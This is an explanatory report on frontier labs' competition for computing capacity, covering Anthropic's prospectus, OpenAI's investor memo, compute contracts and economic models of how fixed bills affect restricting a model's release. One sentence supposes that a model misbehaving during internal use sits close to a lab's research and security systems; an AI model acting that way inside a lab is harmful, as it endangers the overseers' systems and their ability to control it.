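# Competition over computing capacity between frontier AI labs, and how it affects decisions to restrict a model's release

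## What labs use compute for, and what it means to restrict a release

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, and for safety reasons opened it only to selected partners. That same week its closest rival, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, told investors in a memo that building data centres early and aggressively had given it a critical edge over Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the memo. Restricting a release and building data centres both involve computing capacity, which is scarce, and a company that holds a model back still pays for most of the machines that would have run it.

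That resource is *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run AI models. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and it needs a great deal of compute to stay there. Anthropic told potential shareholders in its prospectus that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

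### The companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are young firms that earn most of their revenue from selling access to their models. Google trains the Gemini models, designs its own AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs) and rents them out through its cloud business. Meta, which owns Facebook, also trains models. Elon Musk's lab, xAI, makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX. The labs' main suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing capacity, and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

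Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are also investors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Since May 2026 Anthropic has also rented Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which has a rival lab of its own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". For now, it has little choice but to buy from competitors. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have the cash and credit history to build their own capacity, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of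 Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

Much of what outsiders know about a lab's use of compute comes from one document, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, so outsiders cannot compare its books with Anthropic's. According to the prospectus, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

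### Four uses of one pool

To train a new model, thousands of closely connected chips work on a single job for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Research experiments are smaller and far more numerous. Researchers train small models to find out which designs are worth a large training run, and they test finished models for dangerous abilities. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running a finished model every time someone sends it a request, so the compute needed rises and falls with demand. Internal use is the same computation, done for the lab itself. For example, Claude writes code for Anthropic's engineers, and some of that code goes into building the next Claude.

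Labs now make substantial use of their own models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*). That share of code doesn't show how much compute the work used. A few engineers running many copies of a model all day could use a lot or a little, depending on what they ask for.

The same chips can do most of these jobs. Anthropic runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It has spent years on software that distributes work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic's stated rule is to use capacity wherever it is most productive. Anthropic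 does not disclose how it decides which use is most productive when a research run and a paying customer need the same machine.

These uses conflict because labs don't have enough compute for all of them. In its amended filing, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, Anthropic says that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A lab is *compute-constrained* when its customers and researchers want more compute than it has. In 2025, the coding tool Claude Code became a hit and Anthropic lacked the computing power to meet the demand. A compute-constrained lab can give more chip-hours to one use only by taking them from another. If it declines to sell a model, it can use the machines for other work, whereas a lab with spare machines would leave them idle.

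### What a gigawatt is, and why labs order it early

The industry measures computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, partly because chips differ in how much power they draw. Newer chips tend to draw more, and Google's and Amazon's chips differ from Nvidia's. One rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could power about 8,300 racks, or 600,000 chips, if none of it went to cooling and other overheads. Allowing for those, a gigawatt supports roughly 500,000 chips.

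Anthropic does not publish its capacity in gigawatts. Two people with knowledge of its plans told The Indian Express that it would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, enough for all the homes in Chicago, and that it aimed to double this in 2027. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would spend nearly $40 billion a year, which gives a crude yearly price of about $11 billion per gigawatt.

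I would not lean on the second digit.

If part of the 3.5 gigawatts was not yet running over the summer, the true cost per gigawatt was higher. But about half of the quarter's bill went to short-term rentals at premium prices, so a gigawatt under a long contract should cost less. These figures support only a rough estimate of ten billion dollars a year per gigawatt.

A developer cannot add a gigawatt of computing capacity at short notice, because it has to find a site, get permits, put up the building and fill it with chips that other buyers also want. New facilities can also need grid connections, network upgrades and additional power generation, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The risks Anthropic lists include shortages of chips and data-centre equipment, and delays to power connections caused by permits, lawsuits and supply-chain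 trouble, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The Decoder reports that in the week of its memo to investors, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project it had launched in September 2025 with Nvidia and the cloud company Nscale, because of regulation and the cost of energy.

Labs therefore order capacity early. Anthropic credits part of its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and it has arranged for more TPU capacity to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. A *compute commitment* is a contract to buy or lease capacity over several years. Many are *take-or-pay*, meaning the lab pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. By November 2026, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute, came to about $895 billion.

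Ordering that far ahead means guessing at demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in December 2025 of a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that "it's hard to avoid making a mistake". A lab that orders too much pays for idle machines, while one that orders too little must turn customers away or rent at the last minute. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed its return to an operating loss mainly to this bill and a $2.0 billion charge for its donation-matching programme.

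Assuming a lead time of 12 to 18 months, capacity that came online in April 2026 was ordered between October 2024 and April 2025, almost certainly before anyone could have tested Mythos Preview. By the time a lab decides whether to restrict a model, it has already settled most of its hardware for the year, except for what it can rent at short notice.

### How Anthropic split its compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The table shows where the money went and separates the company's own figures from those Tom's Hardware derived from them.

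| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Company |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Company |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Journalist's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Journalist's estimate |
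| Serving customers as a share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Journalist's calculation |

The 27% is the cost of revenue (the direct cost of what a company sells) divided by the whole compute bill. It is an upper limit, presumably because the cost of revenue can include things other than compute. It excludes people who use Claude for free, and counting them as customers could raise the share to as much as 34%. Either way, about two-thirds of the money went to training, research and internal use. The estimate doesn't break that sum down further, so it doesn't show how much compute went into one big training run and how much into Claude writing code for Anthropic's staff.

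The fall from 44% to 27% partly reflects what Anthropic chose to ration, so it does not prove that serving has become cheap. Revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving little more than doubled, but Anthropic was short of compute throughout. Tom's Hardware points out that the shortage probably held serving costs down as well, because the company could not spend money on serving customers for whom it had no chips. The split is also measured in dollars, and a dollar buys more chip-hours under a long contract than under a short one. Finally, the figures cover one lab for six months, and Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter alone was larger than for that whole half-year.

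Even with those reservations, the proportions help in estimating what a lab saves by not selling a model. The decision to sell directly affects the smaller part of its compute spending. The larger part pays for making models, studying them and using them in-house, all of which can continue when the lab sells nothing new.

### Four decisions about a model

*General release* means making a model available to any paying customer under ordinary terms of use. A *restricted release* is any release narrower than that. A lab can restrict by customer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or by capability, such as by selling a model to everyone but blocking requests for help with breaking into computer networks. It can also do both, by giving vetted customers the full model and everyone else a version that blocks some requests. *Staged access* is a plan to widen access group by group as safeguards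 or defences improve. For example, if a model is good at finding security flaws, the people who maintain the affected software might get it first so that they can fix the flaws before others get access.

A news report that a lab has "held back" or "paused" a model can refer to any of four decisions: whether to train it, whether to use it internally, whether to sell it to a few customers, and whether to sell it to all customers.

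A lab that decides not to train a model avoids any danger the model would have posed. But chips already on order will still be delivered. If hardware accumulates while training is paused, the resulting *compute overhang* allows a larger jump in capability when training resumes.

Internal use draws much less attention because it needs no launch or customers. It may still be the most valuable use of a model that can write code and run experiments, since it speeds up work on the next model. It also has its own risks, because a model that misbehaves inside a lab is close to the lab's research and security systems.

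A lab that sells access to a few customers earns some revenue, learns something about how the model behaves in outside use, and can plan for the computing load. General release brings in the most money but also the heaviest and least predictable load. It also gives access to people the lab has never vetted, including rivals. The lab can still withdraw the model later, which it could not do if it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download.

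Later decisions on this list normally depend on the earlier ones, but a lab can stop at any point. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview and opened it to partners, but in April 2026 it declined, at least at first, to release the model generally. Withholding a model from the market does not necessarily mean a lab has slowed down, because it can still use the model every day to build the next one. A lab can also put off a training run while selling everything it already has.

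The *cost of holding back* is the revenue and competitive position that a lab gives up by restricting or delaying a model. It differs between the four decisions. A lab that only declines to sell a model loses revenue but can still use the model for research, whereas a lab that declines to train it loses both. The cost also depends on the lab's *lead*, the time a rival needs to match its best model. A lab with a year's lead can wait three months and still release the best model on the market, but a lab with a lead of a few weeks may lose customers to the rival in that time, provided the rival has enough compute to serve them.

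## Why a lab commits to more compute while a rival holds back

A lab that holds a model back loses customers only to rivals with enough computing capacity to serve them. In a memo to investors on 8 April 2026, OpenAI claimed to have more capacity than Anthropic and predicted that the gap would grow. The memo's subject line was "Compute is the ballgame", according to taekim's newsletter report on the memo, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

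### OpenAI's memo

OpenAI put its own capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. It estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and expected it to reach 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Quartz reports that OpenAI expected its own capacity to reach the "low-double-digit range" within a year and 30 gigawatts by 2030. "That gap matters because compute is now a product constraint," OpenAI wrote, meaning that a lab short of compute would struggle to improve its products and serve its customers.

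OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and it gave these figures to investors it wanted money from. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that critics had called OpenAI's build-out too costly, and that Anthropic was gaining ground and considering a public share sale. OpenAI also pointed investors to an analysis suggesting that a compute shortage caused the Mythos restriction, a claim that a later section examines. The 30 gigawatts was a plan, and OpenAI said it had identified over 8 of them. A source told taekim that OpenAI could see how to get another 14, which left about 8 to find.

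Later estimates of Anthropic's capacity allow a partial check.

| End of year | OpenAI, by its own account | Anthropic, by OpenAI's estimate | Anthropic, by later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 2 GW |
| 2026 | | 3 to 4 GW | More than 3.5 GW |
| 2027 | | 7 to 8 GW | About 7 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW (target) | | Over 30 GW |

The first and last figures in the right-hand column come from 22V Research (2026), an investor research firm that compiled Anthropic's deals and warned that its timing could be imprecise. The middle two come from the previous section's sources with knowledge of Anthropic's plans. OpenAI seems to have forecast Anthropic's capacity for the next two years well. Its claim that the gap was "widening" now looks weaker, because by September Anthropic's deals suggested it would reach roughly the same 30 gigawatts that OpenAI was aiming for. Neither lab has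 built most of that capacity yet.

### What OpenAI planned to spend

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 OpenAI was giving investors a compute target of $600 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The smaller figure runs only to 2030, so the shorter period explains part of the difference.

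In July OpenAI raised its compute spending projection again, to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan reports $856 billion from an investor presentation of the same month. The two figures may count different things. As a rough check, if OpenAI's capacity rose in a straight line from 1.9 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 30 at the end of 2030, it would average about 16 gigawatts over the five years. At $10 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost about $800 billion. Both July figures are near that total, while $600 billion looks low.

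OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project and said it would resume once regulation and energy costs supported long-term investment, according to The Decoder. In the United States, roughly half the data centres due to open faced delay or cancellation, partly because of a shortage of electrical components, according to reporting cited in Futurism's *Bragging Rights*.

In November, after election results raised fears of tighter scrutiny of data centres and AI stocks fell sharply, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep investing to meet customer demand, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relayed a 1 December report that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, when it expected revenue to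 triple to $105 billion.

### Customers the rival cannot serve

The simplest reason for a lab to buy more compute is to win customers that a rival is turning away. Anthropic said in April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and taekim wrote that Claude often became unusable under the load. OpenAI wanted some of those customers. Its share of American companies' spending on AI had fallen from 50% to 27% while Anthropic's rose to 40%, according to Quartz.

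Many of Anthropic's contracts let such customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Companies often use both labs and shift work between them as new models come out, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research site Sacra.

A rival's decision to restrict a model is a weak reason to order more computing capacity. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, capacity that OpenAI ordered in response to Mythos Preview in April 2026 would arrive between April and October 2027. To use it to serve the customers left waiting, OpenAI would need the restriction to last until then and a model good enough to satisfy them. A lab benefits from a rival's restriction mostly through capacity it ordered earlier. A new order could be justified if the lab believes its rival will be short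 of capacity for years or will keep restricting its best models. OpenAI relied on the first of these beliefs in its memo.

OpenAI had no spare compute for Anthropic's customers either, despite its larger build-out. *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, by 鲍 and 张, relays in Chinese a *New York Times* account in which an unnamed source said OpenAI was still "very short" of compute in September. By then OpenAI had signed contracts with Oracle for 6 gigawatts, most of it still in development, and expanded its deal with Amazon to $138 billion over eight years.

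### Larger training runs

OpenAI told investors that each generation of infrastructure lets it train more capable models. If a rival is withholding a better model, a larger training run is one way to catch up before the rival releases it.

The value of a compute advantage depends on how quickly returns diminish. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described the returns to training as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute adds roughly the same improvement. If so, a lab's advantage depends on the ratio of its compute to its rival's. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts were 1.36 times the 1.4 gigawatts it attributed to Anthropic. Amodei also estimated that the industry's capacity grows about threefold a year. At that rate, Anthropic would need a little over three months to grow from 1.4 to 1.9 gigawatts.

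A three-month lead is useful but hardly decisive. The calculation assumes that both labs give the same share of their compute to training and use it equally well, and the error in either assumption could easily be larger than the gap. More compute also lets a lab try again sooner when a training run fails. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed".

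### Lower cost per unit

OpenAI next argues in the memo that investing in compute creates a beneficial cycle. Better hardware and better models make each answer cheaper to produce, the savings pay for product improvements, and the improved products attract customers whose money pays for more hardware.

Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which helped lower its revenue per dollar of compute from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra. The Tribune reports that the company expects to rent still more compute in the near term. Lower costs also matter because labs compete on price. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

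Committing early to a long contract saves a lab money only if it uses enough of the capacity. If short-term compute costs 50% more than compute under a long contract (the true premium isn't public), a lab that uses less than two-thirds of its contracted capacity pays more per useful chip-hour than a lab that waits and rents only what it needs. Early buyers also commit to a generation of chips, and later buyers may get more computation per dollar.

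### Persuading investors

OpenAI sent the memo to investors, which suggests another reason to commit early. A lab can promise investors more growth if it has already secured the capacity to support it. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion, and both companies were moving towards selling shares to the public.

Investors and lenders have been willing to fund growth that had not happened yet. In November 2025, Anthropic planned to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the build-out, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. The chip company Broadcom conditionally backed much of the roughly $35 billion used to buy the TPU systems, in case Anthropic stopped paying, so the lenders were relying on both companies.

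Investors have reason to discount an announced target and to give more weight to a take-or-pay contract, which a lab must pay for even if the customers don't come. OpenAI could tell investors that it was "planning 30GW by 2030" without paying for any chips. Investors can also lose confidence faster than a lab can cancel its orders. During the November fall in AI stocks, prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares were asking for a lower valuation, while OpenAI was raising more capital.

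### Deterring rivals

A lab might buy computing capacity to discourage its rivals from building their own. Michael Spence argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) that an established firm might build more capacity than it normally uses to deter newcomers. A newcomer that saw the spare capacity would expect the firm to increase output sharply in response to its entry, and would stay away.

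Avinash Dixit, in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), asked whether an established firm would carry out a threat to flood the market once a newcomer had arrived, since doing so would hurt both firms. He concluded that capacity deters a newcomer only to the extent that the firm would use it once the newcomer has entered. The firm will use more than it otherwise would because it has already paid for the plant and cannot recover the money, so only running costs affect how much it produces.

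For example, suppose the market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit costs 30 in capacity and 10 to run, and a newcomer must pay a further 200 to enter. If neither firm has built capacity yet, each faces a cost of 40 per unit. When each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit given the other's output, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400. That exceeds the entry cost, so the newcomer enters.

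If the established firm builds 32 units first, it has already spent the 30 per unit, so it will sell all 32 as long as the price covers the running cost. The newcomer's best reply would be 14 units, which would lower the price to 54 and earn the newcomer 196. That is less than the 200 it costs to enter, so it stays out. The established firm then sells its 32 units at 68 and earns 896, almost as much as the 900 it could earn if entry were impossible.

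The threat depends on the firm being unable to undo its investment in capacity. If it can resell capacity for the full 30, then using a unit again costs it 40, which is 10 to run the unit plus the 30 it gives up by not selling it. Once the newcomer arrives, the firm does best to sell 12 units and go back to producing 20. The newcomer foresees this and enters. With these numbers, the deterrent fails if capacity resells for more than about 12 of the 30 it cost. Building more capacity doesn't help, because the firm would sell the extra as well.

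AI compute has resold at high prices. SpaceX's deal to rent chips to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own AI lab, is worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was also paying premium prices for short-term capacity. A lab that used spare chips to flood the market would give up a lot of money it could earn by renting them out, so a rival has little reason to fear this.

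Capacity works best as a deterrent when demand falls and there is a glut, though that is also when labs are least keen to build more. Spare chips would then fetch little, and a lab with take-or-pay contracts would owe the money anyway, so it might well cut prices to keep its machines busy. Amazon's and Google's own chips are also harder to sublet, because a lab that rents them may need the owner's consent and fewer customers have software that runs on them.

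Another problem is that Anthropic was already in the market and buying compute, rather than deciding whether to enter. It signed a large deal with Google and Broadcom in the same week as the memo. If OpenAI hoped to discourage Anthropic, it failed, though the reported parts of the memo don't show that it had this hope. These models also assume that the product is harmless. The report later covers race models in which a firm chooses how careful to be.

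A lab can hurt its rivals more directly by taking chips they need. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that supply could meet only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. When one lab books a gigawatt, another therefore has to find that capacity elsewhere, probably at a higher price. This hurts rivals even if the first lab would never flood the market. Anthropic warns investors that it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources than us", quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

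### How much to order when demand is uncertain

All these reasons favour buying more compute, but they don't determine how much more. A standard rule covers buyers who must order stock before they know how much customers will want. It says a buyer should order until the probability that the order covers demand equals Cu/(Cu+Co), where Cu is the loss on each unit the buyer falls short and Co is the loss on each unit left unused.

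If F is the probability that the units already ordered will cover demand, one more unit goes unused with probability F and costs the buyer Co. With probability 1 − F a customer wants it, and the buyer avoids losing Cu. The extra unit is worth buying as long as (1 − F) × Cu is larger than F × Co. The buyer should stop when F reaches Cu/(Cu+Co), where the two amounts are equal.

Suppose a dollar of compute earns $2.08 if used and nothing if unused. A lab then loses $1.08 in profit for each dollar of compute it is short, and $1 for each dollar it doesn't use. The shortage loss divided by the sum of the two losses is 1.08/2.08, or 0.52, so the lab should order enough compute to meet demand in 52% of the scenarios it considers. If each dollar of shortage also loses the lab $1 of future business, because the customers it turns away stay with a rival, the ratio rises to 2.08/3.08, or 0.68.

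A lab that thinks demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 10 gigawatts would order about 6.2 gigawatts if it did not fear losing customers for good, and about 7.4 if it did. At $10 billion per gigawatt per year, the extra 1.2 gigawatts would add about $12 billion to its annual bill.

The $2.08 is Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, and we can infer little from it about what the next dollar would have earned. The average includes compute used for training and does not subtract partner fees and other costs that come out of each sale. The next dollar might earn less, since a lab presumably serves its best-paying customers first. But Anthropic was turning paying customers away, so a dollar spent entirely on serving them might have earned much more. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was about $6.80 per dollar spent on serving customers,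 and using that figure instead of $2.08 would make the ratio 0.85.

The answer is sensitive to the other assumptions as well.

| Assumption | Cu | Co | Cu/(Cu+Co) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar earns $2.08 and an unused dollar is lost | $1.08 | $1.00 | 0.52 |
| Falling short also costs $1 of future position | $2.08 | $1.00 | 0.68 |
| The lab recovers 50 cents of an unused dollar through research or resale | $1.08 | $0.50 | 0.68 |
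| A dollar earns $1.72, as in the third quarter of 2026 | $0.72 | $1.00 | 0.42 |
| An unused dollar also adds $2 of expected loss from bankruptcy | $1.08 | $3.00 | 0.26 |

A rival's decision to hold a model back gives a lab reasons both to order more compute and to order less. The lab that is still selling may attract more customers, so it should order more to serve them. But if the rival isn't selling an equivalent model, customers the lab turns away have no better alternative, so a shortage does less harm to its future position. Which effect is larger depends on how long the rival waits. Because compute has to be ordered more than a year ahead, the lab has to guess what its rival will be selling by the time it arrives.

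### Amodei's case for buying less

The last row of the table is a crude version of Amodei's argument. The ordering rule treats every dollar of unused compute as an equal loss, which is reasonable for a company that will survive its mistakes, but a lab that orders far too much may not survive.

In December 2025 Amodei said that some players were "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless risks, and that they pulled "the risk dial too far". Two months later Patel pressed him on why he was not buying as much compute as possible. Amodei expected AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, perhaps within one or two, and such systems would be worth trillions of dollars.

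Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in money. For example, a new drug has to go through trials and reach patients even if an AI discovers it overnight. He thought trillions in revenue might follow the technology by a year or two, or conceivably five. A lab has to reserve its data centres a year or two ahead, before it knows how long the revenue will take.

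He said Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion, annualised, at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill. Even if the forecast growth arrived just one year late, the lab would go bankrupt.

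Amodei also doubted that the extra compute would help much, and asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion worth. Amodei agreed there would be "some gain" but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Patel's argument is more convincing, at least on the size of the gain. If compute grows threefold a year, as Amodei estimates, a lab with $300 billion of compute would need about thirteen months to reach $1 trillion, which is a very large gap in an industry where labs worry about leads of weeks. Patel also pointed out that a lab could use its geniuses for AI research if other companies were slow to hire them. Amodei's stronger argument is about survival, because a thirteen-month lead is of little use to a lab that cannot pay its suppliers.

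Amodei added that a lab first decides how much compute to buy, and demand then determines how much is left for research. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half for training, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand falls short of the forecast, the lab has plenty of compute for research but makes no profit. If demand exceeds the forecast, it makes more money but has less compute for research.

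In the second quarter of 2026, demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity and the company made an operating profit. In the third quarter, demand still exceeded capacity, but the cost of short-term rentals helped push the company back into a loss. A lab that orders too little capacity can therefore lose money too, if it is unwilling to turn customers away or take machines from its researchers.

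### What Anthropic bought afterwards

Within two months of the interview, Anthropic was buying computing capacity on a much larger scale. In the week of OpenAI's memo, it announced the agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Anthropic referred reporters who asked about the memo to its finance chief, Krishna Rao, who had called the deal "our most significant compute commitment to date", according to Quartz. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In November it disclosed total commitments of $895 billion.

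OpenAI said of Amodei's earlier caution that Anthropic had been "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". That was true. Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic's orders would not fully cover a year of tenfold growth, and Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. But Anthropic lost some customers and had a bad quarter because it underestimated demand, whereas overestimating demand could have ruined the company. Anthropic could also buy more without abandoning Amodei's reasoning, because faster growth justified a higher forecast and he had said in February that a lab should commit to hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions.

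Anthropic also had far more money to absorb a mistake. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes the prospectus as reporting $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. At the end of September, Anthropic had about $146.6 billion, including available credit, which was more than twice the $69.8 billion of its commitments due over the following year.

The danger that Amodei described has moved to later years. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic has to pay roughly another $378 billion, or about $116 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

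## How fixed compute bills change the cost of holding back a model

Anthropic will owe most of that money whether or not it has a new model to sell. Under its contract with Amazon, for example, it must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. It can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Keeping a model off the market for safety reasons would not reduce the minimum.

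### What the contracts require

Tom's Hardware went through the October prospectus contract by contract and listed what each one says about leaving.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
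| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | If Microsoft breaches, or for capacity it does not deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | If Nscale breaches or misses its targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | If Lambda breaches or misses its milestones; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
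| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches |

Apart from the SpaceX deal, these contracts let Anthropic leave mainly if a supplier fails to deliver, and not simply because Anthropic now wants less compute.

The strain of holding back a model also depends on when payments are due. Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year, but the reported terms set only a ten-year total. If there are no yearly minimums as well, Anthropic could use less of Amazon's cloud for a quarter and make up the spending later at no extra charge. Rent on a lease comes due regardless. So if Anthropic held a model back for only a few months, leases and monthly rentals would strain its budget more than the large cloud minimums would.

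### Why the published totals differ

Between September and November 2026 the press gave at least five totals for Anthropic's commitments.

| Total | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Deals with six suppliers, from a confidential draft |
| $542 to $567 billion | After the October filing | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
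| $782 to $807 billion | After the October filing | Journalists' sums of the deals named in the prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 12 November | A later total of the same kind |

The lowest figure, $518 billion, comes from a Reuters report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It consists of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business and about $20 billion for AMD. Reuters also reported that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the total or had to pay it whether or not it used the capacity. The first four contracts make up almost exactly that share, so the flexible part was evidently the SpaceX and AMD contracts. Anthropic has since signed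 or enlarged several deals, so the 80% may not hold for later totals.

MarketWatch calculated a total of $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK, and Tom's Hardware gave a range with the same upper end. Both figures include $125 to $150 billion for TPU capacity that Anthropic has reserved without a fixed price. Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion excludes such arrangements. Anthropic estimates them at a further $150 to $175 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). That amount appears to cover the TPU reservation and the AMD deal.

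On a like-for-like basis, without the TPU reservation and the AMD deal, the named deals total about $637 billion. That is $258 billion less than Anthropic's own total, a wider gap than the headlines suggest. Long data-centre leases probably explain much of the difference, since the October filing mentioned other agreements without describing them and some commitments run to 2045. If Anthropic left the SpaceX rentals out of its total because it can cancel them, the unexplained amount is even larger.

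The $900.9 billion figure appears in *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), a Barron's article carried by Mint. The extra $5.5 billion presumably reflects a later amendment.

When a lab decides whether to hold back one model, the amount due soon matters more than these totals. Anthropic expects to spend about $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile, and $69.8 billion of that is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.

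### The bills against revenue

Spread evenly over a year, $69.8 billion is about $17.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter. If revenue stopped growing, payments on the contracts Anthropic has already signed would use up all of it.

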